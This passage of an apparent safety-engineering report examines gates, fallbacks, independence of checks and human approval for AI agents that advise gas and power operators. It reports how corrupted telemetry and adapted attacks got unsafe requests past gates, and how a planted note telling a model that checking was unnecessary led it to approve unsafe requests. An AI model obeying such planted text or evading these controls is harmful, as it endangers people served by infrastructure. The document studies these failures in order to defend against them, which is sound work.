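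In the main series of 590 runs, the model proposed an unlisted tool 15 times under adversarial prompts, and the software blocked every attempt. Mylonas and colleagues also switched off the protections one at a time. Without the checks on settings, half of the malformed requests reached execution. Without the step limit, one run made 14 calls.

The rules do not cover whether the model consulted the right data. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs it chose the wrong tool or settings, for instance reading the generation forecast when the operator had asked about load. The software labelled the figures correctly and let them through, since reading data needs no approval. An operator who overlooked the label could act on the wrong number.

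*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tests a physical gate with real language models. Claude models decided whether solar plants on a simulated local network could export more power without pushing the voltage too high. An enforced gate, applied to decisions the models had already made, removed seven violations and introduced none. Xia then offered the same gate to two of the models as an optional tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all the remaining violations had already passed the gate's checks.

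Enforcement is still useful despite that result. A planted note saying that no verification was needed led the smallest model to approve two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Enforcement protects against that kind of failure, but it cannot correct the gate's mistakes.

None of these gates is a certified protection layer. Mylonas and colleagues assume that their governance software is trustworthy and leave formal verification to later work. *ADMITBench* (2026), which applies a series of gates to industrial advice from language models, states that it is an evaluation tool, not plant protection.

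### Harmful sequences and blocked safe actions

A gate that checks actions one at a time can let a harmful sequence through. Suppose the agent lowers the station's setpoint by 0.05 bar every half hour, from 1.5 bar at midnight to 1.2 bar at three in the morning. Each step stays within the value and rate limits. But the town's pipes store gas under pressure, and much of that reserve is gone by the time people turn on their heating. If the rate limit also applies to increases, restoring the setpoint takes another three hours.

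An agent on a power grid could open several lines one after another, keeping every flow within its rating at each step, until the network could no longer survive the loss of one more line. Rafy tested only single actions. A cap on the total number of openings, such as Chehade and Zhu's limit of three, reduces this problem but does not show which combinations are dangerous.

Simplex solves this in principle, since it defines a recoverable state as one from which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Engineers must first calculate the region of recoverable states, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way designers characterise this region constrains the switching rule. A complete calculation is probably infeasible for a large grid, so engineers could instead require that, after each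 step, the network can still withstand the loss of any one element.

Safety margins can compensate for an inaccurate model, but they also block safe actions. In Xia's study, requiring predicted voltages to stay 0.5% below the limit rejected 51% of safe requests, and a 1% margin rejected all of them. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so these margins would block far fewer on an ordinary day. But a grid under stress runs close to its limits, and operators are likely to want advice then.

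At the pressure station, a gate that wrongly blocked 5% of 2,000 recommendations a year would produce about two false blocks a week. The agent makes a dangerous recommendation only once in five years, so operators would see about 500 false blocks for every correct one. They would have good reason to ask for wider limits, which would remove some of the protection.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

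*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the typical fallback as a simple halt or a basic safe operation. Halting suits a robot arm, but halting infrastructure can cause harm. When a grid stops, hospitals go onto backup generators and water pumps lose power. When a water supply stops, fire hydrants run dry and falling pressure can draw contaminated groundwater in through leaks. The designer of a gate for these systems must choose between harms, and the right choice may change from hour to hour.

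Like Chehade and Zhu's system, TwinGridShield makes no change to the equipment when it rejects an action, which does not relieve lines that are already overloaded. When Rafy tested it with wrong ratings, he excluded trials in which the network was outside its limits before the agent acted. With ratings overstated by 20%, that removed 159 of 1,000 trials. The exclusion makes sense for measuring the gate's errors, but it leaves the gate untested on networks that are already outside their limits.

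Aircraft designers face the same difficulty because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the 777 has a backup that can keep it flying. A grid or water network could similarly fall back on conventional automation that runs the system adequately, though less efficiently than the agent. The agent must then never put the system into a condition that the conventional automation cannot manage, and this restriction gives up some of the agent's benefit.

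CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that AI-enabled processes be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control requires enough time and skilled operators, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode operators' skills. If the station's fallback were a person who needed five minutes to respond, the earlier formula would give 2.4 − 0.01 × (300 + 5), or −0.65 bar, so no starting pressure would leave enough time to recover.

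### Advice that never reaches a controller

All of these gates check commands sent to software or equipment. They do not check some of the most consequential advice, which goes to a person who then issues a work order or adjusts the equipment by hand.

Suppose the station's trip has a PFD of 0.005, based on a proof test every 5,000 hours. The agent notes that the trip has passed every test and suggests skipping the next one, and the maintenance planner agrees. The agent has sent no commands, but skipping the test doubles the interval to 10,000 hours, which doubles both the PFD, to 0.01, and the expected frequency of dangerous overpressure.

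Bypassing the trip has a similar effect. If the agent attributes a nuisance alarm to a faulty sensor, a technician may bypass the trip for a weekend while waiting for a replacement. The trip cannot act during those 48 hours, which adds 48/8,760, or about 0.0055, to its average PFD for the year and roughly doubles it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. For more passive systems, they advise owners to put recommendations through the existing process for managing changes. But in their example of AI-guided generator maintenance, the only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. They do not mention the risk that staff might postpone an inspection because the AI found nothing wrong.

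Owners can extend fixed limits to some of this human work. A maintenance system can block changes to a proof-test date unless a safety engineer authorises them, and a bypass switch can require a key and sound an alarm when the allowed bypass time expires. These limits apply whether an agent or a colleague suggested the action. They do not help when the agent advises waiting. If it attributes a rising pressure reading to a faulty sensor and the operator does nothing, there is no command or work order to block.

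## Independence between the agent and its checks

The calculations for the pressure station multiplied the failure probabilities of the approver and the trip, as if neither had any bearing on the other. For any two safeguards A and B, the exact rule is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Engineers may multiply the failure probabilities of two safeguards to get the probability that both fail only if the second is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. Common-cause failures, in which one cause disables two or more safeguards, break this condition. For example, a technician who calibrates two pressure sensors against the same faulty gauge may leave both reading low, even if each sensor is reliable. An agent creates more opportunities for such failures because the software and people that check it often rely on the same data it uses.

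### Two channels and a shared cause

The trip in the earlier example had a single channel with a dangerous failure rate λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours) and a PFD of 0.00876. Suppose the owner adds an identical second channel with its own sensor, controller and valve, so either channel can shut off the gas alone. The trip now fails only if both channels are broken when a demand arrives.

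Engineers usually allow for common causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each channel's dangerous failures has a cause that disables both channels, and that the rest are independent. At t hours after a test, the chance that both channels have failed separately is about ((1−β)λt)², and the chance that a shared cause has disabled both is about βλt. Averaging over the interval between tests gives

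PFD ≈ ((1−β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

The table shows the result for several values of β, chosen for illustration.

| Common-cause share β | Separate failures (×10⁻⁴) | Shared cause (×10⁻⁴) | Total PFD (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.75 | 2.73 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 4.38 | 5.30 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 8.76 | 9.59 |

The second channel makes the trip about 86 times less likely to fail on demand if the two channels have no common causes of failure. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the improvement is only about ninefold, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining probability of failure.

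Once controller failures are included, the station needs a PFD of 8.3×10⁻⁴ if engineers credit the approval step and 3.3×10⁻⁴ if they do not. A second channel with a 10% common-cause share misses both targets. A third identical channel would lower the total only to about 8.8×10⁻⁴. The owner would do better to reduce the common-cause share, perhaps by buying a different make of sensor, or to test both channels every six months, which would lower the PFD to 4.6×10⁻⁴.

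Even with β at zero, squaring the single channel's average gives 7.7×10⁻⁵, which is lower than the correct figure of 1.02×10⁻⁴. The correct figure is higher because technicians test both channels on the same day, so the chance of being broken peaks for both at the same time, just before the next test.

β is also hard to estimate, because common-cause failures are too rare for one plant to have enough data. Engineers tend to rely on records pooled across plants and on checklists about how similar the channels are and how close together they sit. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents and their approvers.

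### What has to be separate

Physical independence means separate equipment in separate places, so that a single flood or power cut does not disable both safeguards, as it could with two controllers in one cabinet.

Functional independence means the safeguards work in different ways. A spring-loaded relief valve opens under pressure without electricity or software, so a programming error in the trip cannot affect it. Two copies of the same controller in different buildings are physically separate, but they have the same programming errors.

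Data independence requires a check to use different measurements and records from the agent's. The station's trip has its own pressure sensor for this reason. A gate that predicts an action's effects from the agent's readings lacks data independence, even if it runs on another computer and contains no learned component.

Organisational independence concerns the people who design, test and maintain the safeguards. If one team trains the agent, sets the gate's limits and writes the acceptance tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into all three.

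Data independence is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because a diagram of the system will show the agent and the gate as separate boxes. It can also conflict with efforts to make the gate more capable. The station's fixed range of 1.2 to 1.8 bar uses no live data, so false readings cannot affect it, but it also allows 1.2 bar on a freezing morning. To catch that mistake, the gate would need data on the weather and the town's demand for gas, and if those data came from the agent's database, any errors in them would affect both the agent and the gate.

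### Separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped to get functional independence by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, the programs run side by side and a vote among their outputs overrides a mistake in any one of them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

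Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs.

However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, that would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). One pair, written at different universities, failed together 325 times, but their individual failure rates implied about two joint failures if they were independent.

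Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

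Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used students on a class project, that the program was too short to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested statistically whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of those critics later ran such a test on 20 programs and also rejected independence. The team's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that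 redundant hardware works well because parts wear out independently, but that redundancy does not necessarily work as well against design faults in software.

The reply seems convincing on the statistical point, but it doesn't settle how professional teams would have done, since all of these experiments used students. Redundancy still helped in the original experiment. A vote among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, although the individual failure rates imply that it would have fallen to about one in a million if the versions had failed independently.

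*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Writing the programs in different languages did not remove the problem. Among the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and each failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

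Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. But the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419. Voting removed errors that only one program made but not errors that programs shared, much as adding a second trip channel does not remove common-cause failures.

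Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Testing can support more modest claims. To show with 95% confidence that two checks together miss no more than one dangerous recommendation in 100, an owner needs about 300 realistic trials with no joint miss, and to show no more than one in 100,000, about 300,000.

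### Using one language model to check another

Many developers ask a second language model to review the first, which is cheap. The review is less independent than it looks, because language models are trained on overlapping data and, according to measurements, often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

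More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (0 means no correlation and 1 means they always failed together). The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

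These figures give a rough idea of how much a second model is worth as a safeguard. If two models each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.6

On these figures, the second model would miss about six in ten of the first model's mistakes, more than the one in twelve an engineer might expect from its 8% error rate alone.

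Adding more models has diminishing returns. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that would carry as much statistical information as n correlated ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five small models, each given two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. Their average correlation was 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, while the three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so choosing different suppliers did little to make the judges more independent.

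Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more, as their errors had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so an independent checker can still be too inaccurate to be useful.

Using a different kind of automated judge, such as a decision model, may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of decision models and language models were correlated. The study could not establish whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters caused the correlation.

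Giving the same model new instructions does not appear to create much independence either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions, programming language and model across 224 programming problems. Changing the instructions had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Voting among the programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Shared failures were more pronounced on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the permitted range.

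That last result is a bad sign for infrastructure, where the unusual cases are often the dangerous ones. Most of the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested were small or fairly old, and none of these studies measured advice on gas pressures or power lines, so they do not provide a β for the pressure station. But they give an owner good reason to reject a vendor's claim that two models are independent because different companies made them.

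### A gate with its own evidence

Xia's study of November 2026 shows that shared data can matter greatly even when the checker is ordinary engineering software. It used the IEEE 123-bus test feeder, a standard model of a local distribution network, with 26 simulated solar installations. Each of the 1,654 cases was a request for some of these installations to export enough extra power to bring the voltage just below or just above its limit, which a gate had to approve or reject.

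Xia kept two versions of the network. One represented the true physical state and determined whether each request was safe. The other represented what the operator knew from measurements, forecasts and records.

The conventional gate estimated the state of the network, predicted the effect of the request and applied bad-data detection, which uses statistical tests to find inconsistent measurements. On uncorrupted data, it approved only 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then corrupted the telemetry from the solar installations in a way designed to evade these tests, and the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests.

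The alternative gate read voltages from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control. It took up to four readings from the places where the model predicted the largest voltage rise, added the predicted rise to each, and compared the results with the limit. It could then apply a quarter or half of the requested change and check that the network responded as predicted. A request also had to pass the conventional gate.

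| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under corrupted telemetry | Safe requests rejected on honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| Also asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Also checks whether independent meters agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the voltage from independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculates the voltage and tests the response | 3.1% | 22% |

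Asking the same source again barely helped. Comparing the meters with the estimate helped somewhat, but it could miss small, dangerous errors that fell within the meters' normal inaccuracy. Letting the independent readings override the estimate helped much more.

The main percentages are based on fewer cases than the total of 1,654. The 95% and 3.1% come from 147 unsafe requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the 3.1% runs from 1.3% to 7.3%. The 22% comes from 148 safe requests, all within 1% of the voltage limit, and rejections were much rarer among those furthest from the limit. With 16 meters instead of four, the gate approved only 0.2% of unsafe requests but rejected 37% of safe ones.

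The gate did less well when Xia adapted the false data to defeat it. Its prediction still depended partly on what the solar installations reported, a weakness found during development. In a later test on fresh cases, attacks chosen to defeat the gate got 87% of unsafe requests through. When Xia changed the prediction to use the operator's own commands, adapted attacks got 20% through, compared with 11% for unadapted attacks at the same settings. A gate that included the same meter readings in its overall estimate, instead of using them to overrule it, approved 78% of unsafe requests under attacks adapted to it.

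A failure rate of one in five is too high to justify even the tenfold risk reduction that engineers may credit to an ordinary control system. An owner who expects a determined attacker could therefore claim little risk reduction from this gate, although it is far better than the alternative.

Unintentional errors also caused unsafe approvals. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 12%. The meters were independent of the corrupted telemetry but not of this error, because their phase labels came from the same records. An owner therefore has to check which sources of error each safeguard is independent of.

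The study has other limits. Xia, its only author, designed the gate, the test network and the attacks. The network was simulated at separate moments in time, and the attacker could choose only from a fixed set of methods. Reading customers' meters on demand takes minutes, which suits a decision about solar exports better than an emergency. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to a real utility, but the underlying weakness probably will, because the gate uses the same data as the agent.

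Xia also gave Claude models access to the independent meters with no gate in place. Under corrupted telemetry, the models approved none of the 174 unsafe requests in full unless a planted note told them that checking was unnecessary. A simple program that trusted the estimate approved all of them. Independent evidence evidently helps an agent as well as a gate, but once the agent uses those meters, a checker that also relies on them is less independent of the agent.

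### What the approver can see

Xia concludes that agreement provides assurance "only when the checker can see something the agent cannot". Human approvers often see nothing more than the agent does. If a faulty flow meter at the pressure station reads far above the town's actual gas use, the agent may recommend 1.75 bar and cite the high flow as its reason. An operator who looks up the flow on the control-room screen will find the same false number, which seems to confirm the advice.

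The operator may also depend on the agent's choice of what to display. For example, if one of the nightly summaries from CAISO's Genie leaves out a conflicting outage, an approver who reads only the summary will not see the conflict. Even an experienced engineer cannot notice a fact that is missing from every source in front of them.

Shared errors can make two checks much less effective together. Suppose a gate that predicts consequences and a human approver each miss one dangerous recommendation in ten. If their errors were independent, both would miss about one in 100. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous recommendations come from false readings that always deceive both, and that each does better on the other cases, so it still misses one in ten overall. Both would then miss about one in 19, but their separate records would look the same as before. The standard's limit on how often a control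 system may be credited with reducing risk therefore looks sensible here, even if the gate and the approver seem to be separate safeguards.

To get an independent view, the approver would first need separate sensors. The station's owner could install pressure loggers at the far end of the town's network, which would also reveal the low pressure that the trip ignores. A cheaper option is to show the approver the reading from the trip's own sensor, sent over a one-way link so that nothing in the control room can affect the trip. Comparing that reading with the controller's would help staff spot a fault in either sensor. But if the trip's sensor stuck at a low value and nobody noticed the mismatch, it could mislead the approver and disable the trip at the same time.

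The readings also need to reach the approver's display without passing through the agent. If the new loggers send their data to the agent's database and the agent selects what to show, the independent sensors lose much of their value. The display should take its data directly from the instruments, label the source and age of each reading, and keep working when the agent is switched off. It should also show the operating limits from a record that the agent cannot edit.

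Separate reporting lines matter because people decide which discrepancies deserve attention. If the manager who gets credit for the agent's savings also sets the approver's targets, the approver has a reason to dismiss doubtful readings. The approver should be able to report a disagreement to someone responsible for safety who has the authority to suspend the agent's recommendations while a technician checks the sensor. The technician should not have to rely on the agent to identify the faulty instrument.

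## How reliable a human approval step can be

The calculation for the pressure station assumed that the approver would stop nine in ten dangerous recommendations. Independent instruments make that figure more plausible, but an operator who has them can still misread a screen, skip a comparison or accept an explanation because it sounds right. Nuclear engineers have spent more than forty years calculating human error probabilities, which are estimates of how likely a person is to fail at a defined task. Process engineers have a rule of thumb for people who answer alarms, but neither group had in mind a person who judges a machine's advice.

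### What the approver has to do

An approver has to notice the request, understand what it would change, compare it with something they know independently of the agent, decide, and act in time. Some of these steps carry more risk than others. If the control system does nothing without approval, an operator who overlooks a dangerous request blocks it by accident. So does one who lets it expire unanswered, which can happen in Mylonas and colleagues' prototype. This is an advantage over an alarm, because an operator who overlooks an alarm leaves the danger in place.

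A dangerous recommendation therefore gets through mainly when the approver sees it but makes a mistake in understanding, comparing or deciding. If each of those steps fails 3.5% of the time, the approver lets through 1 − 0.965³, or about one dangerous recommendation in ten. If the comparison alone fails 30% of the time, perhaps because the operator rarely opens the second screen, the approver lets through at least three in ten, even if the other steps never fail.

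Overlooking a request is harmless only when doing nothing is safe. If the agent correctly recommends a higher setpoint before a freezing morning and nobody responds, the town runs short of gas. An assessment therefore needs separate error probabilities for approving bad advice and for failing to approve good advice in time. A design change, such as making requests expire sooner, can improve one and worsen the other.

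### THERP, HEART and SPAR-H

In human reliability analysis, an analyst breaks a job into tasks, gives each a base error probability, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or a confusing display.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is the oldest human reliability method still in wide use. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst draws a tree of tasks and looks up the probability of each possible error, such as misreading a meter or skipping a step of a written procedure. The data came from nuclear plants, simulators, process plants, industrial and military records, field studies and experiments with artificial tasks, and the rest came from expert opinion.

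The closest match to an approver in THERP is someone who checks another person's work. The handbook's final edition, from 1983, assumes that this checker misses an error one time in ten on a routine check with written materials and one time in five without them. If the checker has to take their own measurement, the figure is one in 100. These figures suggest that an approver who reads another instrument would miss far fewer errors than one who reads only the agent's explanation.

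The British ergonomist Jerry Williams developed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the 1980s from published research on human performance. The analyst picks one of a few generic tasks and multiplies its error probability by factors for unfavourable conditions, each scaled by how strongly it applies. A fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention starts at 0.09, and a shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that a fifth of the full effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.2 = 3, and the error probability is 0.27. If the analyst judges that half applies, the probability is 0.54. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that methods like this need an expert and are subject to user error.

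SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is quicker to use. It starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, then applies multipliers for eight conditions. Action means something like pressing a button. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) says that diagnosis covers all the thinking, down to simply deciding to act, and that analysts should rarely leave it out. An owner who assessed approval as a mouse click would therefore start from an error probability ten times too low.

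Suppose an operator at the pressure station has barely enough time to consider a request, the screen does not show the recent pressure trend, and two readings conflict. The analyst rates available time as barely adequate (multiplier 10), the interface as poor (10) and the task as moderately complex (2). The multipliers' product M is 200, and 0.01 × 200 gives 2, which cannot be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable conditions, where p₀ is the base probability:

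p = p₀M / (p₀(M − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67

By this estimate, the approver would accept two in three dangerous recommendations. Adding 0.001 for the chance of error in the click itself makes almost no difference. If every condition were rated normal, the same operator would accept about one in 100. Anyone who uses this calculation in a real safety case should check each multiplier against the worksheets in NUREG/CR-6883, the method's 2005 manual.

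The result also depends heavily on how the analyst describes the situation. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice. If time is short only because the conflicting readings take time to sort out, the analyst should penalise either time or complexity, not both. Keeping complexity gives 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. Keeping time gives 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, because the correction no longer applies with only two unfavourable conditions. So one judgement about the cause of a delay moves the estimate from one failure in five to certain failure. Dropping the mildest multiplier, complexity, also raises the result from 0.67 to 1, which is an artefact of the formula, since removing an unfavourable condition should not make people more likely to fail.

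The SPAR-H manual did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) traced most of them to THERP in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Because the two methods share much of their evidence, similar results for an approver only weakly confirm each other.

### The one-in-ten credit for answering an alarm

Process engineers usually avoid these calculations. By convention, they may assume that a trained operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, provided the signal is clear, the operator has enough time, the required action is defined, and the alarm is independent of whatever caused the problem.

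The figure covers the whole chain, in which HSE includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. If the equipment fails 3% of the time and the operator 8%, the chain fails 1 − 0.97 × 0.92, or 10.8% of the time, which is slightly too often to earn the credit. HSE also expects more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for such an alarm than for ordinary ones. An owner who wants credit for reducing risk by more than a factor of ten has to treat the whole chain, operator included, as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511.

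Some people in the industry doubt that operators achieve even a one-in-ten failure rate. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot asks whether owners do enough to ensure that the response works 90% of the time. Nuisance alarms and floods of alarms also make operators less dependable, as *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* discusses. The evaluation tool in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* estimates response time, decision time and working conditions to assess whether an alarm should be credited with a tenfold reduction in risk. It can suggest that more credit might be justified, but confirming a second factor of ten is beyond its scope.

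Owners of AI agents will be tempted to borrow the convention, so it is worth testing an approval step against its conditions.

An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a limit, so it is evidence that something is wrong, even though some alarms are false. An approval request shows the operator only that a decision is due. At the pressure station, a request to approve 1.4 bar looks the same whether that pressure is sensible or will leave the town short of gas. To meet this condition, the owner would need something that marks doubtful recommendations, such as a warning when the agent's flow reading disagrees with a separate meter.

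The station's operators probably have enough time to review each request. Setpoint changes are rarely urgent, and an operator who gets five or six requests a day can spend ten minutes on each. At 48 requests a day, ten minutes each would take eight hours. Whaley and colleagues count observing instruments, gathering information and consulting coworkers as part of the time a diagnosis requires, so an owner should measure how long the full comparison takes, not how long it takes to click. Grid operators who face a new overload every few minutes may well not have enough time.

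A defined action is hard to specify for an approval step. The operator can only accept or reject, but an alarm procedure also states when to act. The station's owner could write a similar rule, such as rejecting any setpoint more than 0.1 bar from the value for the same hour on a comparable day, but a gate could apply that rule far more consistently than a person. Once the owner has moved every rule that can be written down into the gate, the approver is left with the cases that need judgement, for which the one-in-ten figure has the least support.

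Human approval most often fails because it is not independent of the agent. Under the usual engineering test, given in Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an alarm must not use any transmitter, network or other hardware involved in the original fault. A typical approval step fails this test because the approver looks for the agent's errors using readings and explanations that the agent supplied.

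Approval also may not count as a protection layer at all. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* distinguishes an operator who starts something from one who steps in after a deviation has appeared, and it notes that a mistake by the first can be the initiating event, the failure that sets off the accident sequence. HSE's alarm guidance likewise excludes tasks that would start a major accident if the operator got them wrong. When an approver accepts 2.3 bar, no deviation exists yet, and the acceptance creates one.

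An analyst can model the approver as a barrier, because the agent makes the error and the approver has a chance to catch it, or include the approver's effect in the estimated rate of dangerous setpoints. The model should include the approver only once. If the estimate of 0.2 dangerous setpoints a year came from a trial in which operators had already screened the recommendations, multiplying it by one in ten to account for approval would count their screening twice.

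Based on these tests, a basic approval step should get no credit by default. The station's owner could reasonably argue for a credit of one in ten after adding separate readings, a warning for mismatches and enough time for operators to use them, but would still need evidence that operators do use them.

### Requiring two approvers

A common response is to add a second approver. If each approver misses one dangerous recommendation in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss one in 10,000, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. For errors that are not independent, THERP has formulas for the probability that a second task fails when the one before it has failed, where k is the second task's error probability on its own.

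| Level of dependence | Chance that the second approver also misses it | Both miss it, k = 0.01 | Both miss it, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.0006 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.0015 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

High dependence seems a sensible starting assumption for two operators who sit in the same room, read the same explanation and can see each other's decisions. If each alone misses one dangerous recommendation in 100, the pair together miss about one in 200, which is 50 times the rate if their errors were independent. Adding the second approver doubles the labour and roughly halves the error. If each misses one in ten, the pair miss about one in 18.

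The formulas look more precise than they are. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the formulas' weights of 5%, 14.3% and 50% for low, moderate and high dependence had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from experiments in which students started up a simulated nuclear plant. If the earlier action failed in w trials and both actions failed in m of them, the degree of dependence, as a percentage, is

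a = 100(m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Estimates for the eight listed pairs of actions range from 20% to 100%, with a median of about 52%, close to THERP's value for high dependence. This match is weak evidence because every estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and every listed pair had at least one joint failure, which pushes the figures up. The estimates also describe one student performing two actions, so they do not show how two approvers would influence each other. Professional operators made too few errors on the simple simulator for their data to be useful.

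In Yang and Park's preliminary results, dependence between two actions was about 26 percentage points lower when the actions used different areas of the display, after adjusting for other factors. They suggest that sharing part of an interface links people's errors. If that holds for separate people, giving the second approver a different screen with different sources would help more than adding another signature on the same screen. However, not every difference between the actions reduced dependence. It was higher when they called for different kinds of thinking, which Yang and Park attribute to the actions being successive stages of one task.

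Hospitals provide better evidence on two-person checks, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. When a double-check was required, only about 1% of doses got an independent one. In more than 90% of cases, the first nurse had already told the second something that could influence the check, such as the calculated dose. Required double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors.

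Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check although the rules did not require it. People may check better when they have a reason to, or the circumstances in which the nurses chose to check may have differed in other ways. Because the study was observational, its results fit either explanation. They also show that a hospital can comply almost perfectly with a two-person rule while doing almost no independent checking. The same problem would not be visible in a log of two approvals per setpoint.

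A control room could copy the independent version by having the second operator look at the weather, the flow and the trip's pressure reading, then write down a setpoint before seeing the agent's recommendation. That takes longer, so it probably suits a few large changes better than every request.

The same correction applies when one of the pair is software. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI with modest accuracy can still make work safer as a second check on a person. Its example pairs a person who catches 80% of hazards with an AI that catches 60%. It multiplies their failure rates to get a joint failure rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, which is 12 percentage points better than the person alone. Under THERP's high dependence level, the AI would miss 70% of the hazards that the person missed, so the joint failure rate would be 14% and the improvement 6 points.

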